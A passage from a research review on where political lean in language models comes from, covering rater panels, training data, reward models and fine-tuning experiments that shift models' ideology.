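*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers many more kinds of people, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries rating answers from 21 models in 8,011 live conversations. The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes an answer good and encouraged them to raise controversial subjects. The models' rankings changed with the raters. Llama-7b ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7b ranked seven places higher among those in Africa.

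Kirk and colleagues also simulated small panels choosing one model for everybody. Panels of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited other people less well. Panels of 100 white Americans picked models that did well with the population as a whole, but left non-white people worse off than a representative panel did. An average satisfaction score can therefore hide a minority's dissatisfaction. This could also happen with a political minority, but PRISM can't show whether it does because its demographic questions covered religion and ethnicity, not political views.

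Some preferences may be common to all kinds of raters. PRISM participants gave lower scores to refusals and, to a lesser extent, to phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions". If liberals and conservatives both dislike such answers, their ratings will push a model towards stating opinions, whatever the mix of raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain why hiring more raters doesn't solve this kind of problem. Random errors shrink as the number of ratings grows, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that many raters share, so the reward model learns it. They focus on bias caused by stress among raters, which they offer as a hypothesis without data.

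A small exploratory experiment used PRISM to test whether a model picks up raters' opinions from their ratings of everyday conversation. The experimenters tuned four copies of a very small model, each on about 600 non-political comparisons from raters in the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico. They then gave the copies 2,556 survey questions on subjects such as religion and the environment. No copy reliably matched opinion in its raters' country better than the other copies did. The copies differed in style, with the American one using more colons and the British one more question marks. With so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and it compared countries rather than political parties. Still, its result does not support the idea that raters' politics spread through ratings of unrelated things, and neither does the larger study's finding that emotional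 awareness did not affect toxicity.

### Raters who disagree with themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a rating often doesn't reflect anything the rater believes, although all the studies above assume it does. One PRISM participant rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The typical PluriHarms rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on about a third of the pairs of similar requests.

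The less consistent half of raters was also more lenient, rating requests about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. In their simulations with panels of five, the verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew the panel only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew it from the less consistent half.

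The 18.6% figure probably overstates the effect of inconsistency, because replacing half the raters at random would also change some borderline verdicts. The measure also counts raters as inconsistent if their scores vary a lot within a theme such as privacy, even though some privacy requests are more harmful than others. A careful rater who draws those distinctions could therefore look less reliable than one who marks everything as dangerous.

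Political views didn't predict which raters were inconsistent, so removing those raters shouldn't by itself make a panel more liberal or conservative. It would make the panel stricter about harm, and a chatbot tuned on its judgements might refuse more requests, though Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a model to test this. If the chatbot did refuse more, a company could unintentionally make it more cautious through routine quality control, and users whose political requests it refused might reasonably suspect bias.

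### What balancing a panel would do

A common proposal is to hire equal numbers of liberals and conservatives. To illustrate with invented numbers how this might change the ratings, suppose that 80% of liberal raters and 30% of conservative raters prefer answer A, which favours the left, to answer B. If the panel is 70% liberal and 30% conservative, 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of raters prefer A. If the panel is balanced, 55% do.

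Suppose the model gives each answer half the time before preference tuning. At β = 0.1, a light penalty for moving away from the starting model, the tuned model's odds of giving an answer equal the panel's odds of preferring it, raised to the tenth power. Panel odds of 65 to 35 become about 490 to 1, and odds of 55 to 45 become about 7 to 1.

| Liberals on the panel | Panel prefers A | Tuned model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
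| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 65% | 65% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 98% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 45% | 45% | 12% |

Balancing the panel reduces the lean without removing it. The model still gives A 88% of the time because the liberals in this example agree with one another more than the conservatives do. To get an even split, the company would need a panel that is 60% conservative, and it could work out that figure only if it had already decided that an even split was the right result.

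In the table, reducing the liberal share of raters from 70% to 60% barely changes the model at β = 0.1, but going from 50% to 40% changes it a great deal. A company that replaced a few raters and saw no difference could therefore wrongly conclude that raters don't matter. The mix of raters would matter less if guidelines required everyone to prefer answers that give both sides.

### Simulated Democrats and Republicans

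The closest thing to a direct test uses simulated raters. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) tuned pairs of identical models with DPO. One model in each pair learned from feedback that was 90% Democratic and 10% Republican, and the other from the reverse. They generated this feedback from Pew surveys. For each question, a simulated Democrat preferred the available answer most popular among real Democrats, and a simulated Republican preferred the one most popular among real Republicans.

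They then asked the models 160 political questions that hadn't been part of the training. The two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 41% of them differently, compared with 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12% for Mistral-7B. Some of these differences may be due to chance, and the researchers didn't train two copies on the same feedback to measure how many. The direction of the differences is more convincing, because in all five runs for each model, the copy with mostly Democratic feedback gave answers that were on average more popular with Democrats.

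The effect also spread between political subjects, though unevenly. When the researchers removed a subject area such as economic policy from training, the Qwen copies still differed on about 40% of the questions in that area, or 34% with another prompt format. Mistral showed a consistent political shift mainly on economics and welfare, and GPT-OSS was less predictable. At least in some models, raters who judge answers about immigration could therefore affect answers about taxes. Critics need this kind of generalisation to explain ChatGPT's economic views, but here it came from feedback on political questions.

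Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the experiment to produce a visible effect. They trained on the 500 questions in their training set that most divided the parties. Their simulated raters were also far more partisan than real ones, because a simulated Democrat always chose the available answer most popular with Democrats, even if only slightly more than half of them supported it. Real liberals and conservatives often disagree among themselves, as the participants in the Ali study did. With gentler training, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%. The experiment shows that raters' politics can change a model's politics, but not how much they have changed any commercial chatbot's.

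A smaller test, with only one run per condition, measured the effect of mixing the feedback. Two copies of a half-billion-parameter Qwen model differed on 31.9% of questions when their feedback was entirely separate, on 16.9% when half of each copy's feedback came from the whole survey population, and on 3.8% when all of it did. Mixing makes the copies more alike but not necessarily neutral, just as the balanced panel in the example still favours A.

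These results matter more if companies train on feedback from their own users, who then act as the raters. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans that Törnberg and colleagues draw on, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. A company could therefore end up with raters who lean toward one party without selecting for it. The researchers' simulations suggest that models and their audiences could then make each other more partisan, but only if users care enough about a model's politics and the company lets feedback change the model enough.

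### The experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would start with one model that has been through supervised fine-tuning and one set of answer pairs, with about as many political prompts as companies use. Researchers would recruit several hundred liberals and several hundred conservatives without screening them for agreement with the developers. Both groups would judge the same pairs without guidelines. New raters from both groups would then judge those pairs using a company's actual guidelines.

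The researchers would tune several copies of the model on each set of judgements to separate real differences from chance. They would need to try more than one value of β, because the table shows that β strongly affects the outcome. They would then give every copy open political questions and matched requests from the left and right, none of which the raters had seen.

If the liberal and conservative models leaned left by the same amount even without guidelines, raters' politics could not explain the lean. If the models differed without guidelines but not with them, the company's guidelines would be overriding its raters' opinions, and any remaining lean would have to come from the guidelines or an earlier stage of training. If the models differed both with and without guidelines, the critics would be right that raters matter, and the size of the gap would show how much a different panel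 could change a model's lean.

A small version need not be expensive. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 in total. A company could start even more cheaply by confidentially asking its current raters about their politics, giving more weight to the past judgements of whichever side is outnumbered, and retraining the reward model to see whether its scores for political answers change.

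## At which stage of training the lean appears

Another way to test the rater explanation is to follow one model through training. If raters cause the lean, it should be absent from the base model and from the version fine-tuned on example answers, and appear only after the model learns from preference judgements. Outsiders can't run this test on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their makers keep the earlier versions private, so the evidence comes from old OpenAI models and open models.

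### Early comparisons pointed to tuning

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with Americans who had answered Pew surveys. They gave each model the surveys' multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to each option, a method that works even with a base model that can't follow instructions. Their similarity score is 1 when a model's answers have the same distribution as a group's.

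| OpenAI model | Match with conservatives | Match with liberals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| davinci (base) | 0.773 | 0.774 |
| text-davinci-001 (tuned) | 0.707 | 0.715 |
| text-davinci-002 (tuned) | 0.748 | 0.767 |
| text-davinci-003 (tuned) | 0.683 | 0.721 |

The base model matched liberals and conservatives equally well, and the gap in favour of liberals grew with each tuned version. The last version also matched both groups worse than the base model did. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, while liberals and conservatives disagree among themselves. For example, it gave Joe Biden 99% approval. In theory, a light penalty produces this kind of amplification.

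The tuned OpenAI models moved towards the views of educated, high-income and less religious people, as well as liberals. Santurkar and colleagues noted that these groups resembled the InstructGPT contractors in some respects, but warned that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated its commercial models. The shift also fits the idea that tuning teaches models to write like educated professionals. AI21's tuned model behaved much like the base models, so tuning did not always have such a strong effect.

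Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political questionnaires to 24 conversational models and five base models. Most questionnaires placed the conversational models left of centre, while the base models scored near the centre. But 42% of the base models' answers were invalid, compared with 11% of the conversational models'. Software interpreted the answers, and when Rozado checked a sample, he agreed with only 56% of its interpretations for base models. A model that answers at random will also score near the centre, and Rozado called this part of the study inconclusive.

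In 2025, Rozado found a slight left lean in base models' vocabulary, policy proposals and descriptions of politicians, but not in their questionnaire answers. Every base model had a smaller overall lean than any of the 20 conversational models. Fulay and colleagues cite early work by Perez and others in which models gave right-leaning answers on some topics.

These studies are now mostly of historical interest because companies have replaced the models they tested. They suggested that tuning was the likely source of the lean, but they treated tuning as a single step and did not examine the training data.

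### What the training data contains

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examines Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, three open model families whose pretraining data does not overlap. The researchers had the data and a saved model from each training stage only for Olmo 3. Two language models classified sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

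| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | Supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
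| Olmo 3 preference data | DPO | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the data at every stage of training, which supports Meta's explanation that the text itself leans left. The ratio is much higher in the post-training data, although a smaller share of that data is political. It is highest in the example answers, which the model trains on before any preference tuning. The pattern is stronger in the data for the earlier OLMo 2, whose example answers contain nearly 12 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one.

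Quality filtering does not seem to have caused the skew. Dolmino 3, the more heavily filtered of Olmo's two pretraining datasets, has a slightly lower ratio than Dolma 3.

On news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, mostly because it mistook left-leaning articles for neutral ones. Ceron and colleagues therefore suspect that they have underestimated the share of left-leaning documents. But the classifier also labelled 14% of neutral articles as partisan. About 95% of the documents in these datasets are neutral, so even a much lower false-positive rate could shift the ratios in either direction.

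As a check, the researchers counted documents from news outlets with a known lean and found that 80% to 86% came from left-leaning outlets. This check is limited because they counted only documents that the classifier had already marked as partisan, and 74 of the 94 outlets on their list leaned left. Still, it suggests that the imbalance arises partly because most of the popular American news sites on the list lean left.

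Post-training adds more skew on some subjects than on others. In OLMo 2's pretraining data, 79% of the documents that took a position on civil rights and equality supported the liberal side, and in its example answers 97% did. On free markets and deregulation, the share in favour was 24% in pretraining and 29% in the example answers. This may help explain why ChatGPT favoured regulating corporations in Rozado's early tests. If OpenAI's data resembled OLMo's, scepticism about markets was already in the pretraining text, and post-training changed it little.

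### Other models wrote most of the post-training answers

The skew in Olmo's post-training data did not come from a panel of human raters. Many of the prompts came from real users, but the developers replaced example answers from older OpenAI models with new ones from GPT-4.1, according to their technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025). For many preference pairs, they automatically marked the answer from Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as better than the one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. For others, an OpenAI model picked the better answer. OLMo 2 also relied on synthetic preferences, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), so it doesn't provide a separate test of human raters.

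A new model can therefore pick up a left lean from an older model's answers, so an open model's lean may depend partly on decisions at OpenAI or Alibaba that its developers can't see. Human raters may still be partly responsible, because their judgements may have helped to shape GPT-4.1.

Safety training probably accounts for some of the skew. Three safety datasets supply the prompts for about 5% of Olmo 3's example answers and 10% of its preference data. When Ceron and colleagues grouped the political documents by topic, common clusters in the post-training data contained words such as "stereotypes", "inclusive" and "respectful" next to "request" and "assistant". These clusters look like answers in which an assistant declines to insult a group. If the classifier counted many of these answers as left-leaning, that would fit Hagendorff's claim that harmlessness, as companies practise it, reflects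 progressive ideas.

The ratio for preference data is particularly hard to interpret, because DPO learns from the difference between a winning and a losing answer. If both answers in a pair lean left, the pair adds two left-leaning texts to the count but does little to move the model left. A better measure would compare the political lean of the winning answers with that of the losing ones.

### What the correlation between data and models can show

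Ceron and colleagues also tested whether models take the positions found in their training data. They used 239 policy statements from European voting guides, varied the wording, and collected 2,160 answers per statement from each model. They scored each model and each dataset from −1 (always opposed) to 1 (always in favour) on eight issues, including migration, welfare and the environment.

The scores of models and their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. For Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 in the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.93 after DPO. The direction of Olmo's views stayed the same throughout, and later stages mostly changed their strength. Falcon's base model had a correlation of 0.88. Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, partly because the model gave so many invalid answers.

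The base models' answers are good evidence that a lean can exist before post-training, but the correlation is weaker evidence that the training text caused it. Four of the eight issues are named after a left-wing position, such as expanded welfare, and four after a right-wing one, such as restricted migration. A dataset and a model that both lean left tend to score positively on the first four and negatively on the other four. This produces a high correlation regardless of where the model's lean came from.

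The four pretraining datasets are also too similar to show which one a model's positions came from. The positions in them have an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would match datasets it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own training data. Ceron and colleagues say that their results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the model.

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), by contrast, found no significant correlation between models' leanings on issues from US Supreme Court cases and their post-training data. Ceron and colleagues, however, cite the same paper as finding a strong correlation with pretraining data. To settle the matter, someone would have to train the same model twice, once on the usual text and once on text with a different political balance.

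### Reward models have leanings of their own

A reward model is meant to predict what raters prefer, but developers usually build it from an existing language model, which already contains associations of its own. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied how long these associations last. They had noticed earlier that two reward models, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, scored different answers highest when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. The model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest.

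The new study trained its own pairs of reward models on identical data with identical settings. The models built on Llama ranked words about agency, such as "success" and "ability", higher than those built on Gemma did, and ranked words about communion, such as "family" and "friendship", lower. The gap narrowed with more data, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to fade. Even that many did not close the gap between models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma.

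Agency and communion don't correspond to left and right, since a conservative may care most about freedom or about family, and so may a liberal. The study's results on moral foundations don't match the left-right divide either. Llama's reward models favoured authority and fairness, while Gemma's favoured care, loyalty and purity, so each combined a value that American liberals emphasise with at least one that conservatives do. The experiment shows that identical judgements can produce reward models with different values, but it doesn't show that any base model makes its reward model left-wing.

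In a September 2024 study, Fulay and colleagues looked for a left lean in reward models directly by comparing their scores for 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three publicly available reward models trained on ordinary preference data all favoured the left. That lean could reflect the raters, but Christian's evidence suggests it could also come from the language models they were built on.

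Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models on pairs of true and false statements instead of preferences. They used four datasets and Pythia models of three sizes, and 11 of the 12 combinations still favoured the left. They had removed the few political examples from the data before training. They also tested whether the true statements happened to be written in a left-leaning style, but style seemed to explain the result for only one dataset.

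A lean that appears after training on basic facts can arise without any political preference among raters. One possible cause is that Pythia learned to associate left-leaning claims with reliable writing during pretraining. Its training text, the Pile, has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning text of the four pretraining datasets that Ceron and colleagues measured. However, Pythia was also the model whose political positions were least clear. The lean did not extend to taxes, where both kinds of reward model preferred right-leaning statements.

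Later work complicates this account. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with survey respondents and found that the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, a group that is not typically left-wing. Two of the seven appear to be among the models that Fulay and colleagues found to favour the left.

Different methods may explain the conflict. Fulay and colleagues compared the scores of paired statements, while Elle turned the scores into a distribution of opinion and looked for the group with the most similar distribution. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will match a group whose members disagree with one another, whatever their politics. The order of the scores matters more for preference tuning, so comparing paired statements is the more relevant test of a political lean.

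### Mistakes about economics

A left lean is easier to judge on questions of fact than on questions of value. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict the direction of 10,490 causal effects reported in leading economics and finance journals, such as whether a policy raised or lowered employment. Supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results for 1,056 of these effects.

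Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate when the published result suited supporters of intervention. The average gap in accuracy was 8.5 percentage points for closed models and 14.2 for open ones. If the models followed the evidence, they should have done about equally well on both kinds of finding, so this gap is hard to justify with the accuracy argument.

Part of the gap may come from sensible guessing. Of the 878 contested findings that matched one side's expectation, 58% were what supporters of intervention expected, and a model that has learned this will do better on those. Matching the two groups of findings for difficulty reduced the overall gap only from 10.5 points to 9.5.

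Lee and colleagues also compared two Qwen models with their base versions.

| Model | Accuracy gap, base | Accuracy gap, tuned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 11.5 points | 16.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.9 points | 20.3 points |

The gap existed before post-training, which widened it but also made the models more accurate overall. The base models' mistakes were split fairly evenly between the two sides, while the tuned models' mistakes leaned towards intervention. Both pairs of base and tuned models come from one company, so they aren't enough evidence that tuning usually does this.

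The lean does not seem inevitable. Three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were slightly more accurate when the result suited supporters of free markets. Their developers may have corrected the bias, deliberately or not, but outsiders can't tell at which stage of training without access to the base models.

### How a model can become more balanced and lean left

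Tam compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that tuning made the model less partisan, which seems to contradict the other results. The base version completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, by praising free enterprise and limited government, and completed one about the ACLU, a civil liberties group, as if it were a member. The tuned version described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

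Tam also measured the change inside the model. Tam trained a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to separate Republican from Democratic politicians using the model's internal activity as it processed 190,491 of their tweets. Tam then scored both versions on 84 prompts with the probe. The base version's scores covered a range of 1.753, and the tuned version's covered about 0.4.

But Tam trained the probe on the tuned version and warns against reading the base version's scores as measures of partisanship. The narrower range shows that the prompts differ less on this one scale after tuning. The generated text is better evidence that the model became more balanced.

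The tuned model had stopped writing in partisan language, but its internal activity still distinguished the two parties' language. Given one tweet from each party, the probe could use that activity to rank the Republican one higher about 93% of the time. But five internal features that Tam linked to partisan talking points, some of which were active in the base version, were inactive in the tuned version on all 84 prompts. These results come from one small model, and others may work differently.

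Tam reconciles this with the studies that find a left lean by pointing to their forced-choice format, which rules out the balanced answer the model would otherwise give. To see how both results can be true, suppose a model responds to the statement that the government should regulate corporations more.

| Version | Gives both sides | Agrees | Disagrees | Agrees if it must choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
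| Base | 10% | 45% | 45% | 50% |
| Tuned | 96% | 3% | 1% | 75% |

The last column assumes that forcing a choice removes the balanced answer and leaves the odds between the other two answers unchanged. One-sided answers fall from 90% to 4%, so the model's ordinary output looks much more neutral, but on a forced-choice test the model goes from no lean to agreeing three times out of four.

A slight political preference among raters is enough to produce this. With β = 0.1, the formula for preference tuning gives exactly these figures if 62% of raters prefer the balanced answer to agreement, 65% prefer it to disagreement, and 53% prefer agreement to disagreement. Because the raters mainly want balance, their 53 to 47 split between the one-sided answers hardly affects ordinary replies, but it determines which side the model favors when it can't give a balanced answer.

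That small difference could come from raters' politics, but a slight slant in the guidelines would have the same effect, as would a reward model that inherited a preference from its base model. Supervised fine-tuning on left-leaning example answers could also make such answers more likely before preference tuning began.

Tam suggests that the left lean may therefore be an artefact of the test. This explanation is probably too generous, because the choice a model makes under pressure also matters outside questionnaires. When The Washington Post asked models to answer within 30 words, without making them agree or disagree, several still gave only the left's arguments. A user who asks for a one-line recommendation creates much the same pressure.

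## What happens when a model is trained towards one side

A developer may want a chatbot to favour low taxes without changing its answers on crime or race. Rozado could not test whether such a narrow change is possible with RightWingGPT, because he chose conservative answers on many subjects at once. Later experiments, which train a model on one subject and then question it about others, suggest that a developer can cheaply move a model in a chosen direction but has much less control over how far the change spreads.

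### Two hundred answers about economics

For *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) ran the most thorough of these experiments. They had a Claude model answer each of 200 technical economics questions from right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced points of view. On the best tax base, for example, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption, the left-leaning one favours taxing capital income and wealth, and the balanced one weighs efficiency against fairness. The instructions required dry academic prose and ruled out parties, politicians and culture-war subjects. All three sets of answers passed OpenAI's moderation check.

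The researchers then trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on each set, using supervised fine-tuning. In a forced-choice test of 159 questions on subjects such as criminal justice, health and relationships, the original model picked the left-leaning option 70% of the time. The share fell to 42% after right-leaning training and rose to 86% after left-leaning training. Right-leaning training lowered the left-leaning share on criminal justice questions from 96% to 51%, even though the economics answers used for training never discussed that subject.

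Balanced training also moved the model right, to 59%. Graham and colleagues suggest that even balanced economics is to the right of what GPT-4.1 would normally write. The 44-point gap between the left- and right-leaning copies is therefore the most reliable result, because those copies differ only in the slant of their training answers.

The right-leaning copy's preferences were not very firm. It picked the left-leaning option 23% of the time when that option came second and 62% when it came first. The published 42% averages the two orders, which removes the order bias but hides how much the model's choices depended on the order.

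### Breadth and amplification

Graham and colleagues call this spread "ideological generalisation" and measure it in two ways. Breadth is the range of subjects, absent from the training data, on which a model's answers shift. To measure it, they asked open questions and had GPT-4.1 score each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For each subject:

shift = average score after training − average score before training

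The right-leaning copy shifted right on all ten political and cultural subjects, and the left-leaning copy shifted left on all ten, each by an average of 0.20. Answers about everyday matters such as food and shopping also moved. Answers about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved, so the training had not just disturbed all the answers.

Amplification is how much further training shifts a model than showing it some of the same examples does. For comparison, the researchers put five training answers in the original model's system prompt and told the model to keep the same style and values on all topics.

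amplification = shift from training − shift from prompting

| Examples | Economics, prompting | Economics, training | Ten other subjects, prompting | Ten other subjects, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right-leaning | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| Left-leaning | +0.17 | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.20 |

Prompting produced most of the shift on economics in both directions. On other subjects, prompting with the left-leaning examples worked almost as well as training on them, but prompting with the right-leaning examples had almost no effect. Nearly all the amplification was therefore on the right. GPT-4.1 already leaned left, and its earlier training may have weakened the effect of a right-leaning prompt.

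Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of training, but warn that training can change a model's answers on subjects that prompting doesn't affect. For someone building a conservative model, the warning matters more than the recommendation, because a trial with right-leaning examples in the prompt would have suggested that the change would stay within economics, when training also changed answers on other subjects.

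### Extreme answers

The researchers also wrote 85 prompts to draw out hard-right views and 85 for hard-left ones. A judge model scored the answers from 0, for no extreme content, to 1. The table includes two more copies of GPT-4.1, trained on answers about music.

| Training answers | Hard-right score | Hard-left score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
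| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-coded musical taste | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Left-coded musical taste | 0.28 | 0.40 |

When asked only what it thought about Black people, the right-leaning economics copy attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences and played down discrimination. Another copy, trained on the same arguments in a more conversational style, endorsed a largely genetic explanation of racial gaps in IQ scores. The left-leaning copy argued that redistributing power usually requires violence or the threat of it, but the prompt had asked for the best case for violent revolution.

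A model that merely stopped explaining its objections would score as more extreme, because the judge gave middling marks to answers that stayed neutral or refused without a reason. This may be why training on right-leaning economics raised the hard-left score and training on balanced economics raised both scores. The right-leaning and balanced copies first tied on hard-right views, but when the researchers repeated that test with more answers per prompt, the right-leaning copy scored 0.40, the balanced copy 0.29 and the original model 0.14.

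### From musical taste to politics

The model that scored 0.65 was a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on 100 short answers expressing a preference for country music over hip-hop, a right-coded taste. The answers never mentioned a party or policy. Unexplained refusals can't account for the score, because the judge gave those lower scores. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties, the original GPT-4.1 agreed most with the Greens, while the trained copy agreed most with the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the German parliament.

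However, these answers were about more than sound. One recommended songs for children with "lyrics that aren't filthy", which expresses a moral attitude as well as a taste. The model may have learned to imitate the kind of person who talks this way and then answered political questions as that person would. Graham and colleagues favour this kind of explanation but did not test it.

Terry (2026) found no such pattern in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. He trained one copy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams from the American South and another to name favourites from coastal states, using about 100 examples for each. Both copies changed in similar ways, expressing more support for gun rights and abortion, although he had expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal.

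Some of the trained models' explanations were incoherent, so the training may have damaged the models. It may also have taught them to state opinions, which the original model usually declined to do. A team's name reveals much less about a speaker than a sentence about why country music feels more real, which could explain why Terry found no partisan direction.

The music result supports the argument that raters are a source of political bias, because it shows that training on answers that never mention politics can still change a model's politics. But every answer in that training set expressed the same taste, whereas ordinary raters want different things and mostly judge whether an answer is useful. The small experiment with PRISM ratings, which were closer to ordinary rating, found no clear political effect.

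### What earlier experiments had shown

Researchers already knew that training a model on overtly political answers about one topic can shift its views on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7B, both now obsolete, on about 1,000 partisan answers on a single topic, after removing questions that touched on the other topics in the study. Right-leaning answers about race made GPT-3.5 lean strongly right on science. Just 100 right-leaning answers about gender shifted Llama-2-7B's views on the economy and race, but hardly changed its views on immigration.

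Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 both to write the partisan answers and to judge the results, so the judge might have been detecting its own partisan phrasing. They checked this with a different judge and with the Political Compass, and the shifts remained. The newer experiment shows that training data can shift a model's political leaning without being openly partisan.

PoliTune, a 2024 project at Brown University, tested whether a developer could move a model left or right. Agiza and colleagues used a larger Llama model to turn Truth Social posts into 2,800 right-leaning preference pairs and Reddit posts into 2,300 left-leaning ones. Training on these pairs with DPO moved the models as intended and required only a single graphics processor. But they tested the models only with the Political Compass and with direct questions about the model's ideology, the Republican Party, Donald Trump or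 Bernie Sanders, so they learned little about whether the shift spread to less political subjects.

Their data also mixed political values with advice about whom to believe. In one right-leaning pair, the preferred answer relied on the Heritage Foundation, Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer relied on fact-checkers, The New York Times and the BBC. A developer who wanted to instill only conservative values would also have taught the model which sources to trust on matters of fact.

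Training can also teach one model several ideologies and let the prompt select among them. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues (2024) did this for Swiss parties in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints*, using 100,000 comments by parliamentary candidates. Each prompt named a party, and the model was trained to prefer a comment by one of that party's candidates over one by a candidate of another party. When asked whether the state should do more for equal opportunities in education, ChatGPT gave almost the same progressive answer for every party, while the trained Llama 3 model gave distinct answers. People preferred the trained model's answers in about 60% of comparisons.

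Stammbach and colleagues then had GPT-4o combine the parties' answers into a balanced overview. Attributing each view to a named party might also keep that view from becoming the model's default, but they did not test this.

### Other models and diluted training

Graham and colleagues repeated their experiment on the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 and found smaller effects. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved the model's open answers right by 0.04, and training on left-leaning ones moved them left by 0.09. Balanced answers moved them right by 0.06, more than the right-leaning answers did. On the forced-choice test, the three trained copies came out in the expected order. The difference between left- and right-leaning training also appeared in this second model, but the effect of right-leaning answers is less certain.

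Mixing in neutral data reduced both shifts, but more of the left shift remained. Adding 200 everyday and coding questions to the 200 economics questions cut the average right shift in GPT-4.1 from 0.20 to 0.02, and only two of the ten subjects still showed a clear change. The left shift fell only to 0.10, and all ten subjects still showed a clear change. The answers to the added questions came from the original GPT-4.1, so they may have pulled each copy back towards its starting point, which was already left of centre.

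Openly political answers may shift a model even when they make up a smaller share of the training data. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 partisan answers about gender still shifted Llama-2-7B's views on other topics when mixed with about 50 times as many general examples. The general examples alone moved the model somewhat to the left, so "neutral" training data may need checking too.

The measurements in the newer study are fairly robust. Judges from three other model families gave very similar results, which partly answers the objection Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) raise in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* that researchers often use judge models without validating them. Different language models could still make the same mistakes, however. Training on human-written text from think tanks also shifted the model in the expected directions, though by less. The researchers trained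 only one copy on each dataset, so they don't know how much a second run would differ.

These experiments also differ from how a laboratory builds a chatbot. The researchers trained a finished model on a few hundred answers with a consistent slant. A laboratory uses far more varied data, and its later preference tuning and safety training might remove an unwanted shift or merely make it harder to see. The results apply more directly to a small company that fine-tunes someone else's model. Fifty answers of workplace advice that emphasized diversity and inclusion moved GPT-4.1 left almost as far as the left-leaning economics answers did.

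### Declared ideologies and corrections

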